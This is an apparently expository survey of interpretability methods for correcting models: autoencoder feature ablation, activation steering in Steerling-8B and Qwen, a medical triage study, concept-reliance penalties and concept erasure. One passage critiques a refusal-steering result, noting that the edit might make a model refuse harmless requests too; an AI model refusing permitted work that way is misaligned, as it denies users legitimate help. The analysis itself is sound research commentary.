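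(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before)

In the original experiment with Pythia, this score would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports much lower average scores on Gemma-2-2B, 0.17 after ablating 10 features and 0.35 after ablating 500, with a widely used autoencoder of about 65,000 features. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, since the benchmark edits a single layer and averages over several tasks. But the low scores give no reason to expect the success on Pythia to carry over.

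Chanin's main finding is that the benchmark is unreliable. He trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion words and word fragments and scored them during training. With 500 features ablated, the scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With 10 features ablated, they fell for two of the four. He also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features so he could directly measure how well each autoencoder recovered them. When he ablated many features, better autoencoders tended to score lower. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use this benchmark to evaluate autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues had found that scores rose during training, but their training runs were much shorter, and most of the rise came in the first tenth.

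Given Chanin's results, a higher benchmark score is no evidence that an autoencoder would help someone correct a model. The results don't show that human judgement fails on larger models, because no person judged any features in the tests.

Estimating the effects of so many features also takes a lot of computation as models grow. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace the gradient calculations with a regression. They record the features' activations on many texts and fit a weighted sum that predicts the answer, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The features with nonzero weights are the ones to inspect. On a task that tests whether a correction carries over to data from new conditions, they report comparable accuracy with much less computation. Their experiments as a whole cover models with up to 9 billion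 parameters. But features that predict the answer may not cause it. When several features carry the same signal, this kind of regression also tends to keep one and drop the others, so a person who deleted a pronoun feature might never see its substitutes.

### Effects on other tasks

In the biography test, the edited model was used only to supply activations to one classifier. If the same copy of Pythia also had to write text, switching off the features that respond to "she" might damage its use of pronouns.

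In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, such as addition and science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they switched off the parts of the model that contributed most. When those parts were large building blocks, this hurt other tasks nearly as much as the task itself. The average difference in damage was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they estimated the contributions. Neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the important ones varied so much between examples that those shared by at least half the examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons for a typical example.

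Preliminary evidence from Li and Subramani suggests that lists of autoencoder features are not both specific and consistent either. If so, SHIFT has a further weakness, because it selects features by their average effect over many texts. A biography that reveals gender in an unusual way, such as by naming a women's college, might activate a feature that SHIFT did not select.

Other researchers have looked for corrections that remove less. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that switching off features to reduce bias also lowers a model's performance on later tasks, and proposes a gentler change to the activations that avoids this loss. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes intervening earlier, by correcting the weight changes through which a model learns a shortcut during further training. The model then keeps its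 representation of the concept involved and can still use it where relevant.

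## Turning concepts up or down while a language model runs

Ablation can only switch a feature off. Steering lets a person raise or lower a concept by a chosen amount while the model runs. At one or more layers, the program replaces the activations **h** with

**h** + *γ***e**

Here **e** is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and *γ* is the strength. A positive *γ* pushes the output towards the concept, and a negative *γ* pushes it away.

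Suppose that a feature for formal tone has an activation of 3 on one text and 0 on another. Ablation subtracts 3 from the first and leaves the second alone. Steering with *γ* = −5 subtracts 5 from both, which leaves −2 and −5, values the model may never have met in training. Steering can therefore add a concept that was absent, but it also has more scope for side effects. Neither method changes the model's weights, so a person can undo it at once, whereas retraining affects every later answer. (A later section covers steering applied during training.)

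Researchers usually have to estimate the concept direction from examples after training. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, learns a direction for each named concept during training and uses those directions to compute its output.

### A language model with a vocabulary of concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built the model. A language model first tagged 44 million short passages of web text, academic writing, mathematics and code. The researchers clustered and merged about 500 million tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts. A second model then labelled the training text, some 11 billion passages, with these concepts. A later section describes a study in which human annotators judged the concepts' names.

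Steerling-8B has 8 billion adjustable numbers and fills in blanked-out words in blocks, where most language models write one word after another. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the activations for each word into three parts:

**h** = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ**K**ᵢ + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ**U**ⱼ + **r**

The first sum covers the labelled concepts, each with a direction **K**ᵢ and an activation *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The second sum covers about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual **r** is the part of **h** that the two sums leave out. The score for each possible output word is a weighted sum of the numbers in **h**, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus one from the residual.

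Suppose "ambulance" gets a score of 5.0. A concept for heart attacks would add 4.0 to the score at full activation. Its activation is 0.6, so it contributes 2.4. Other labelled concepts contribute 0.4, unlabelled concepts 1.6 and the residual 0.6. Setting the heart-attack concept to zero lowers the score to 2.6 and makes "ambulance" less likely.

This arithmetic is exact only for the last step. Earlier layers, which nobody can read, determine how active each concept is. The edit also works only if the residual keeps its old value. Because **r** is what remains of **h** after subtracting the two sums, recalculating it after the edit would restore exactly what the person had removed.

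Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions in the base model, and the residual accounts for the rest. That figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output a person can edit by name. For someone correcting the model, the unlabelled concepts act as a side channel, like those that Debot and Marra measured in smaller models. Training penalises overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, but the measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when Guide Labs trained the model further to follow instructions. More of what a person removes from one part may therefore survive in the other.

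### From an output to a correction

Steerling-8B supports a version of the correction loop that needs no retraining:

1. The program adds up each concept's contributions over a passage of output and ranks the concepts. It can also score how much each word of the prompt mattered.
2. It retrieves training passages similar to the output.
3. A person decides which concept is at fault and chooses whether to lower it or raise another.
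4. The model runs again with the change.

For the second step, the program averages the model's internal representation of the output passage. A small network converts this average into the format of a searchable index of the training text, and the program returns the closest matches. In a test with 1,000 passages taken from the index itself, the search found the original among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but Madsen and colleagues say that the matches show similarity and not influence, since measuring influence would mean estimating how the model would behave if it had not been trained on a given passage.

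In the third step, using the same *γ* for every concept would change the word scores much more for some concepts than for others. The program therefore sets each concept's *γ* by dividing a fixed target by the largest increase that one unit of the concept's direction can cause in any word's score. With a target of 4, a concept that can raise a score by at most 0.5 per unit gets a *γ* of 8, and a concept that can raise a score by at most 2 gets a *γ* of 2.

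Lowering a concept can also promote unrelated words. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing from the word scores, words about publishing became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because the direction lowers their scores. If the direction adds 2 to the score of "journal" and subtracts 1 from that of "problem", subtracting three times the direction lowers "journal" by 6 and raises "problem" by 3. The program avoids this by subtracting only the positive effects, so "problem" keeps its score. It also pushes against the concept in the earlier layers.

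Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies the loop to harmful requests. In one example, someone asks which household materials could make an explosive, and the unedited model lists some. The researchers then copy in a refusal's pattern of concept activations, and the model outputs, "I can not help with that." On a sample of harmful prompts, suppressing concepts and copying this pattern cut the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%.

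The reduction is large, but the evidence for it is limited. Guide Labs says the method beats fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a different one, LLaMA-8B. Copying in a refusal also doesn't depend on diagnosing the fault, since the same pattern could make the model refuse a harmless request. Guide Labs reports no test on harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

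### The developer's own measurements

Madsen and colleagues tested steering more systematically on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The steered model wrote a short passage for each concept, and a language model gave the passage two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for quality. The researchers combined the two average scores using the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either average is low. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

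| Base model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First training run, prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First training run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After a second run, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the writing was worse. Steering after the first training run also often failed with less common concepts. Roughly a third of these never became active in the concept layer, however strong the steering. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the lack of steering during training. They therefore added four short phases to the second training run, in which they injected concept directions and trained the model to express them.

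In a smaller experiment, further training without these phases raised the harmonic mean to 1.09, and adding them raised it to 1.19, mainly by improving quality. Yet the finished base model reached only 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved before the second run. Madsen and colleagues don't report how well prompting works after that run, which may have improved prompting too, since it improved the model in general. So their results give no reason to prefer steering to prompting for introducing a concept. They are less informative about removing one, which a correction usually requires. Written instructions may be a weaker alternative for removal, as they were when He and colleagues told language models to ignore a factor.

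The loss in capability from the concept layer is hard to isolate. On seven standard benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. It beat two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. The instruction-following version averaged 33.6% on six different benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%. But the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the concept layer may explain only part of the gaps.

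Madsen and colleagues also trained small models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They conclude that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. This comparison is cleaner, but it relies on curves fitted to models much smaller than Steerling-8B. If the curves held exactly, the models with the layer would have lower error after unlimited training. Madsen and colleagues explain that the layer took up most of the smallest models (89% of one with 10 million adjustable numbers), which made their early results worse and their progress appear faster. The same distortion makes the curves a poor guide to the layer's effect on Steerling-8B. All these figures, for both steering and capability, come from the model's developer.

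### Steering a model that misses emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested whether steering can correct mistakes. They used 400 short medical cases, and three physicians decided which contained a hazard that required action. A physician had written 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. The models assessed each case and recommended what to do. A program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

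Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model from Alibaba, detected 65. The researchers then tried several ways of steering each model and counted how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many correct detections it lost. For Steerling-8B, they counted only the cases written by the physician.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
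|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to a high but normal value | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features of an autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
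| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B broke more answers than it fixed, and worked no better than changing random concepts. The first row shows what Basu and colleagues call the best hazard-concept setting. That setting switches hazard concepts off, which should make a model miss more hazards, so it probably corrected answers by chance.

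The random edit supports this reading. After it, the model detected 44 of the 132 hazards, about as many as before, but largely different ones. It detected 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught, so its first answer hardly predicted its second. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers with some randomness in word choice, and mention switching this off only for the experiments with vectors. Finding out how many answers would have changed without the edit would require rerunning the unedited model with a different random seed.

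Steerling-8B also had little skill at the task for steering to work with. It raised the alarm for 35% of hazards and 30% of harmless cases, so its alarms were almost unrelated to danger. Basu and colleagues cite Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February announcement of a base model, which continues a text and has not been trained to follow instructions. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* (2026), an outside user's account, confirms that this version only completes text. In June, three months after the triage study, Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) described a version trained on instructions.

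The weak baseline also affects the choice of concepts. For each case, a program selected the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards. If detection was close to chance, those differences were mostly noise, and the selected "hazard" concepts were not much better than random ones. The selected concepts' average activation was 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones.

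Basu and colleagues describe the library as 33,732 medical concepts, but Madsen and colleagues describe a general one that covers law, philosophy, code and tone of voice as well as medicine. Basu and colleagues also report that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, and conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the model's output. But nearly all activations should be close to zero, because Madsen and colleagues designed the finished layer to use only the 32 most active labelled concepts for each word, about 0.1% of the library. A fairer test would use the later version, let clinicians choose the concepts, and push the concept directions through several layers, as Guide Labs does. Basu and colleagues overwrote values only in the concept layer.

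### An autoencoder that changed nothing

For Qwen, Basu and colleagues trained their own sparse autoencoder at the model's middle layer, using only the 62,662 words and word fragments in the 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on about 2 billion. On average, 1,455 features (9%) were active at once, compared with at most 0.3% in the autoencoders for Pythia's layer outputs. The Qwen autoencoder was therefore hardly sparse, and there is little reason to expect its features to be readable.

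A statistical test linked 3,695 of the features to hazards. Basu and colleagues fixed the top 20 at their average level in detected hazards, then at twice that level, and no answer changed from a miss to a detection or the reverse. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Fixing 20 features when more than a thousand are active may also be too small an edit to matter.

But it is odd that nothing changed at all, because the procedure replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which should have altered a few answers by itself. Fixing random features changed nothing either. The edit may never have reached the rest of the model, and Basu and colleagues report no check that it did. The result is therefore weak evidence against steering with autoencoder features, and it does not bear on the ablations that worked in Pythia.

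### The vector that fixed a quarter of the misses

The more successful edits used a difference of averages. Basu and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations over the hazards it had detected, subtracted the average over those it had missed, and scaled the result to length 1. Adding ten times this vector at layer 23 corrected 19 missed hazards and reversed 4 correct detections. The edit at layer 22, which the study presents as a separate method, used a vector calculated the same way.

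The effect depended on the vector's strength. At a strength of 1, the layer-23 vector fixed five answers and broke five, while a random vector fixed seven and broke seven. At 5, the random vector made the model worse overall, so the layer-23 vector's direction probably contributed to the gains at high strength. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could try a random vector at 10.

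Even so, the figure of 19 out of 79 may overstate how well the vector works. The researchers tested the vector on the same hazards they used to calculate it, and they report no test on new cases. They also don't report how many new false alarms it caused. A vector that makes a model recommend urgent care more often would catch more hazards but also raise more false alarms. Qwen had correctly cleared 216 harmless cases. If the vector turned 7% of those into false alarms, there would be about 15 of them, equal to the net gain in hazards caught.

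Many of the misses were also scoring errors. Qwen often wrote that someone should contact the patient's healthcare provider, but the list of phrases used for scoring did not include that wording. With a better list, the number of detected hazards rose from 65 to 105, so about half of the 79 answers that supposedly needed correcting were already acceptable. Basu and colleagues reply that steered and unsteered answers were scored with the same list. But a steered answer could still count as a correction merely because its wording changed to "call your doctor". The vector may partly capture the difference between addressing a patient and addressing a colleague.

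### What a probe could read

Basu and colleagues draw their main conclusion by comparing these results with those of a probe. They trained the probe to tell hazards from harmless cases using Qwen's activations, averaged over the words of the input. At layer 23 its AUROC was 0.982. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 400 cases form 36,864 such pairs, and this AUROC corresponds to ranking about 36,200 of them correctly.

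The study describes a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, which comes from subtracting the 45.1% of hazards detected from an AUROC of 98.2%. The two figures aren't comparable, because a detection rate depends on the threshold for flagging a case and an AUROC measures only how well the cases are ranked. Measured by accuracy over all 400 cases, the probe scored 96% and Qwen's answers 70%, a gap of 26 points even with the original list of phrases.

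A gap of that size would still matter, but the probe may not have measured what Qwen had learned about danger. It already reached an AUROC of 0.964 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so the words alone were enough to separate most hazards from harmless cases. The probe could also have relied on where each case came from. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the physician's cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that used only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues do not report the probe's results for each source separately.

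The distinction between what a model represents and what it uses therefore still holds, as expected from Belinkov's account of probing, but this study doesn't reliably measure how large the difference is. It also doesn't justify the broader claim that steering faces a fundamental limit, because it tested only one task, with one vague baseline and one poorly trained autoencoder. Its most practical suggestion is to leave the model's answer unchanged and use the probe to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. Anyone who tried this would first need to test the probe on hazards and harmless messages from the same source.

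## Penalising reliance on a concept during training

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so someone has to apply it every time the model runs. A developer can also use a concept direction during training to penalise the model for relying on the concept, and the finished model then needs no further edit. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on image classifiers and language models. The image experiments show the penalty's effect more clearly, because the researchers could control the shortcut exactly.

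### From a direction to a penalty

The method has four steps:

1. A person names a concept and collects examples with and without it.
2. The program takes the difference between the two sets' average activations at one layer, scaled to length 1, as the concept direction **v**.
3. For each training example, the program measures the attribution *ν*, which is how much the model's score *s* depends on **v**.
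4. Training minimises the task loss *R* plus a penalty:

*R* + *λ* · average of *ν*²

In the gradient form of the penalty, *ν* = ∇*s* · **v**, the rate at which the score changes when the activations **z** move along **v**. In the gradient-times-input form, *ν* = (∇*s* · **v**)(**z** · **v**), which multiplies that rate by how far the activations extend along **v**. Both forms follow the same idea as Ross and colleagues' penalty on input gradients, but with a concept in place of marked pixels.

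Suppose the layer holds only two numbers. As in the opening section, *b* is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and *g* is +1 for water and −1 for land. The first number is *z*₁ = *b* + 3*g*, which mixes the bird with the background, and the second is *z*₂ = *b*. The score is *s* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂, and its target is *b*. Changing the background from land to water raises *z*₁ by 6 and does not change *z*₂, so **v** = (1, 0), and the gradient form gives *ν* = *w*₁.

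When bird and background always agree, the score is (4*w*₁ + *w*₂)·*b*, and any weights with 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 fit the labels perfectly. Ordinary training from zero weights ends at *w*₁ = 4/17 and *w*₂ = 1/17, because *z*₁ varies four times as much as *z*₂. With the penalty, the total loss is zero only at *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1.

| Training | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Score, waterbird over water | Score, waterbird over land |
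|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| With the penalty | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Any positive *λ* gives this result, because a perfect fit exists that ignores the background. When the shortcut predicts better than the intended feature, no such fit exists, and *λ* determines how much accuracy the developer gives up. Since *z*₁ is always 4 or −4 in this data, the gradient-times-input penalty is 16*λw*₁², which leads to the same weights. Fel and colleagues prove that seven forms of the penalty lead to the same weights whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed activations and an equally accurate solution exists that ignores **v**.

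The penalty has to act on the gradient of the score, not the gradient of the error. With a squared error, the error's gradient along **v** is proportional to (*s* − target)·*w*₁, which is zero wherever the model fits the data perfectly, even if it relies only on the background.

In networks with more complicated scores, the forms of the penalty can differ. A gradient can miss reliance on a concept when the network responds to it in steps, as with the grey square on the digits. Some of the other forms test larger changes in the activations. Deletion removes the part of the activations that lies along **v**, and shuffling replaces it with the corresponding part from another example. Both penalise the squared change in the score.

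### Having a concept and scoring by it

For the résumé screener from the opening section, the penalty applies only if changing the applicant's gender would change the score. The shuffled form replaces the gender component of each applicant's activations with another applicant's and penalises any change in the score. This isolates the effect of gender only if swapping the component along **v** changes nothing else. If the résumés used to find **v** also differed in profession, the penalty would discourage the model from using relevant experience.

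Reliance is harder to check than expression. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge can usually check an output for a concept, but can't tell from a résumé and its score whether the score depended on gender. Measuring reliance requires access to the model's computation.

*Deep Concept Removal* (2023) describes a method that penalises a network for representing a concept in its activations. During training, the method repeatedly fits a linear classifier to detect the concept in the activations, and penalises the length of the classifier's weight vector. If the activations contained nothing about the concept, the vector would be zero. But a network can also shorten the vector by scaling up all its activations, which removes no information. A résumé screener trained this way would have to lose the concept of gender altogether, including for harmless uses such as choosing the right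 pronoun in a summary.

### Waterbirds without counterexamples

Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training pictures show the bird on its usual background. Each of the 256 test birds appears once on water and once on land, so each of the four combinations of bird type and background has 128 test pictures. They started from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and trained either only a new final part (the readout) or the whole network.

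| What training could change | Where the penalty acted | Worst-group accuracy with the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| A linear readout | Final activations | Above 95% |
| A small neural network as the readout | Final activations | Above 94% |
| The whole network | Final activations | 93% to 97.7% |
| The whole network | An intermediate layer | 85.9% to 93.8% |

Ordinary training of the whole network gave 51.6% accuracy in the worst group. A classifier that used only the background would have scored 0% there, so this network was already using the bird to some extent, but the background still led it to the wrong answer in about half of the group's pictures. The penalty only had to make the network rely more on the bird and less on the background, and it already represented both. A network trained from scratch on the same pictures might never have learned to recognise the birds, and a penalty on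 the background would then leave it with few useful features.

At the intermediate layer, shuffling gave the best result and gradient times input the worst. This is consistent with gradients being less reliable when many more layers separate the penalty from the score, but one dataset isn't enough to establish that.

The comparison with ordinary training isn't quite fair, because the penalised models had extra information. To find the background direction, the researchers used 128 more pictures, showing 64 birds on both backgrounds. They didn't use labels for the kind of bird, but each pair shows how a picture changes when only the background does. The training set doesn't contain this information. Pairs are easy to make for Waterbirds, whose pictures are composites, but much harder to get for real photographs. The pairs might also allow simpler corrections, such as penalising any difference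 between the scores for two pictures of the same bird. A comparison with that method would show how much the concept direction itself contributes.

### Why the average difference works better than a probe

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the right direction. Fel and colleagues froze the original network and compared penalties along the difference of averages with penalties along the direction of an ordinary probe, finding both directions from the same balanced pictures. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of averages and about 80% with the probe. They used the same penalty strengths for both, so a strength chosen for the probe might narrow the gap. A different probe, fitted by least squares, gave only 61% to 63%.

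In the two-number example, a probe can detect the background perfectly and still be a bad target for the penalty. The most accurate way to detect the background is to compute *z*₁ − *z*₂, which equals 3*g* because the bird cancels out. The probe's direction is therefore (1, −1), and a penalty along it is zero whenever *w*₁ = *w*₂. Training can satisfy the penalty by setting both weights to 0.2, which still fits every training label. The score is then 0.2 × (3*g* + 2*b*). For a waterbird over land it is −0.2, so the penalised model still gets the bird wrong.

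The general reason is that a probe has to discount everything else that affects the activations, so it tilts away from **v**, the direction in which the concept moves them. If **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together, the least-squares probe points along **Σ**⁻¹**v** instead of **v**. The two directions coincide when the activations vary equally in every direction, which they rarely do. A model is insensitive to the concept when moving the activations along **v** doesn't change its score.

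Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, had reached a similar conclusion with an earlier version of the gradient penalty. They added artificial shortcuts to pictures, such as a timestamp, and measured how this moved the activations. They then compared directions from different methods with the true movement, using a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction. Several common kinds of probe scored below 0.6, while a direction based on the correlation between the activations and the concept labels scored above 0.9. With yes-or-no labels, their formula for the correlation-based direction gives the same direction as the difference of averages. They also found that heat maps of where a direction responded could look sensible even when the direction was poor.

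A weakness of the difference of averages is that it picks up anything that varies with the concept. In the two-number example, the difference computed from the confounded training data would be (8, 2), which includes the bird. A penalty along this direction is zero only when *w*₂ = −4*w*₁, which gives every training picture a score of zero, so the model could not both satisfy the penalty and do the task. The examples used to find **v** therefore have to break the link between the shortcut and the label, even if the training set doesn't.

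### Limiting the rule to some cases

CBDebug can't forbid a concept for one class while allowing it for others. Dreyer and colleagues make this possible by applying the penalty only to the chosen class's score, so a network could learn to ignore collars when it predicts blond hair and still use them for other classes.

Fel and colleagues also make the penalty depend on what else is in the picture, using features from a sparse autoencoder. In one test, they trained the readout of a golf-ball classifier to rely on a tee when one was visible and otherwise on the ball. In pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the golf-ball score by about 27%, and covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. In pictures without a tee, the classifier behaved like one trained to rely on the ball.

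They repeated the test with a watermark in place of the tee, and the model followed that rule too. A watermark is a poor reason to identify a golf ball, so the method will enforce a bad rule as readily as a good one. These tests also measured changes in the score, so they show that the researchers could control which feature the model relied on, but not that the new rules made its answers more accurate.

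### Chest X-rays, with a language model choosing the features

In the Waterbirds experiment, someone has to suspect the background already. To test whether the search for a shortcut could be automated, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. They took 1,152 training X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. They trained only a linear readout on top of a frozen network for medical images.

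The search worked as follows:

1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the network's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without pneumothorax.
2. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5 saw the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and rated from 0 to 10 how suspect the feature was.
3. The program used the features rated 8 or higher to score another set of X-rays. Within each diagnosis, it paired high-scoring X-rays with low-scoring ones.
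4. It took the average difference between the pairs as the main direction and added further directions in which the differences varied most.
5. Training penalised reliance on all these directions.

In one version, the prompt told Claude that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and asked about tubes and lines. Claude's ratings selected 24 features. In the other version, the prompt did not mention drains and asked only for cues that were not themselves evidence of pneumothorax. That version produced 38 features, including 18 of the first 24 and others for heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

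Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training the same readout on data balanced for drains gave 56.0%. With the directions based on Claude's ratings, several penalised models matched or exceeded 56.0%, and the two versions of the prompt worked about equally well. Fel and colleagues suggest that some models may have exceeded it because balancing the drains doesn't address monitor leads or image borders, which may also have been linked to the diagnosis. They also suggest that a single direction can't cover all drains, because drains vary in side, course and position.

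Chance is another possible reason. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so each patient counts for four percentage points. A score of 56.0% means 14 of 25, with a 95% margin of error from roughly 37% to 75%. Averaging over three training runs does little to reduce this uncertainty, because all three were tested on the same patients. The experiment is good evidence that the penalties improved on ordinary training, but weak evidence that they beat training on balanced data, which itself did little better than random guessing on its worst group.

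The method also depended on labels for drains in two places, although Claude never saw them. The researchers chose every setting, including the number of directions to penalise, by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which can't be calculated without those labels. They had also balanced the 600 X-rays scored in the third step for drains and diagnosis. A hospital that didn't suspect drains would have no such labels and would have to choose its settings another way. The experiment doesn't show how well the correction would then work.

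### Removing the concept instead

An older approach, concept erasure, changes the activations so that a classifier can no longer detect the concept in them. *Null It Out* (2020) uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats for a set number of rounds.

INLP can remove too much. In the two-number example, its first classifier might use *z*₁ − *z*₂. Removing that direction leaves only the sum *z*₁ + *z*₂ = 3*g* + 2*b*, which still reveals the background. The next round removes the sum too, which also removes the remaining information about the bird. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) recommends a single projection along the difference of averages. This projection blocked linear classifiers in one step, while INLP needed several, and it disturbed the remaining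 information less. Once the concept was no longer linearly detectable, further rounds of INLP had about the same effect as removing random directions.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same with and without the concept. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average output depends only on the average activation, and for standard losses, replacing every example with its group's average can't make the loss worse. If the groups have the same average, the classifier then can't tell them apart.

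Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE uses the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations. In the two-number example, it subtracts the probe's estimate *z*₁ − *z*₂ = 3*g* from *z*₁, which leaves (*b*, *b*). Plain projection would leave (0, *b*), needlessly discarding the bird information in *z*₁.

Erasure is still meant to limit what a model uses. *LEACE* argues that a model can't use a concept that no classifier can detect, provided the classifiers considered are powerful enough compared with the model. Linear classifiers often aren't powerful enough, because the layers after the edit can compute nonlinear functions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore tests erased representations with nonlinear classifiers too.

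Making a protected attribute harder to read from a model's activations also doesn't guarantee fairer answers. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) compared INLP with adversarial training, in which a model learns to defeat a second network that tries to detect the attribute. A classifier could recover the attribute from the model's activations with 66.6% accuracy after INLP and 84.3% after adversarial training. Yet the adversarially trained model treated the protected groups more equally. The share of positive cases it recognised differed between the groups by 13.0 percentage points, compared with 25.1 for the INLP model. It was also more accurate on its task (74.3% against 68.5%).

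On Waterbirds with a frozen network, erasure and the reliance penalties gave similar worst-group accuracy. Erasure reduced the original background detector to near chance, while the penalties changed only the readout and so left the detector as accurate as before. On the chest X-rays, with a drain direction based on labels, erasure and the penalties both closed most of the gap to balanced training. The penalties gave clearly higher accuracy only when Fel and colleagues trained the whole Waterbirds network and intervened at the intermediate layer.

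### What becomes of the concept

Freezing the layers below the penalty leaves the concept's representation unchanged, and the readout learns to ignore it. Dreyer and colleagues freeze these layers for this reason. If training can change them, the result is harder to predict.

The concept may remain readable even if the network no longer uses it. When Fel and colleagues trained the whole Waterbirds network with the gradient penalty on its final activations, the original background detector stayed almost perfect, with an AUROC near 1.0. The result was similar for every penalty they tried at the intermediate layer, with AUROCs from 0.98 to 1.0.

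The model may also move the concept to a direction that the penalty doesn't cover. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (2021) warned that a model trained not to use its tenth concept might relearn the same concept as its eleventh. In the two-number example, the lower layers could do this by changing *z*₂ from *b* to *b* + *g*. The penalty along (1, 0) would still be zero, but the score would depend on the background again. As the opening section mentioned, the background direction moved in this way on Waterbirds when the penalty stayed fixed on the original direction. It hardly changed without a penalty.

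Fel and colleagues explain this with a small linear model in which they block one direction completely, as a very strong penalty would. The model's errors then correlate with the missing feature, so every training step pushes the lower layers to supply that feature along directions the readout still uses. The model starts rebuilding the feature at once, however cleanly it was removed. If training continues long enough with the same direction blocked, the model returns to its original reliance on the feature.

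Stopping training early can help when acceptable features carry much of the same information as the unwanted one. In a version of the linear model where acceptable features explained 90% of the unwanted feature's variance, the model at first recovered performance by using them more. At the best stopping point, it had regained about 98% of the performance lost to the block while relying on the unwanted feature just over half as much as it originally did. When the features were unrelated, stopping early did not help.

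The researchers recomputed the background direction during training, usually every 100 steps. In a test with gradient times input, when they recomputed it every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they updated it every 5,000 steps, the network's reliance on the background grew back between updates. The right interval depends on how fast the network is learning, so a developer has to find it by experiment.

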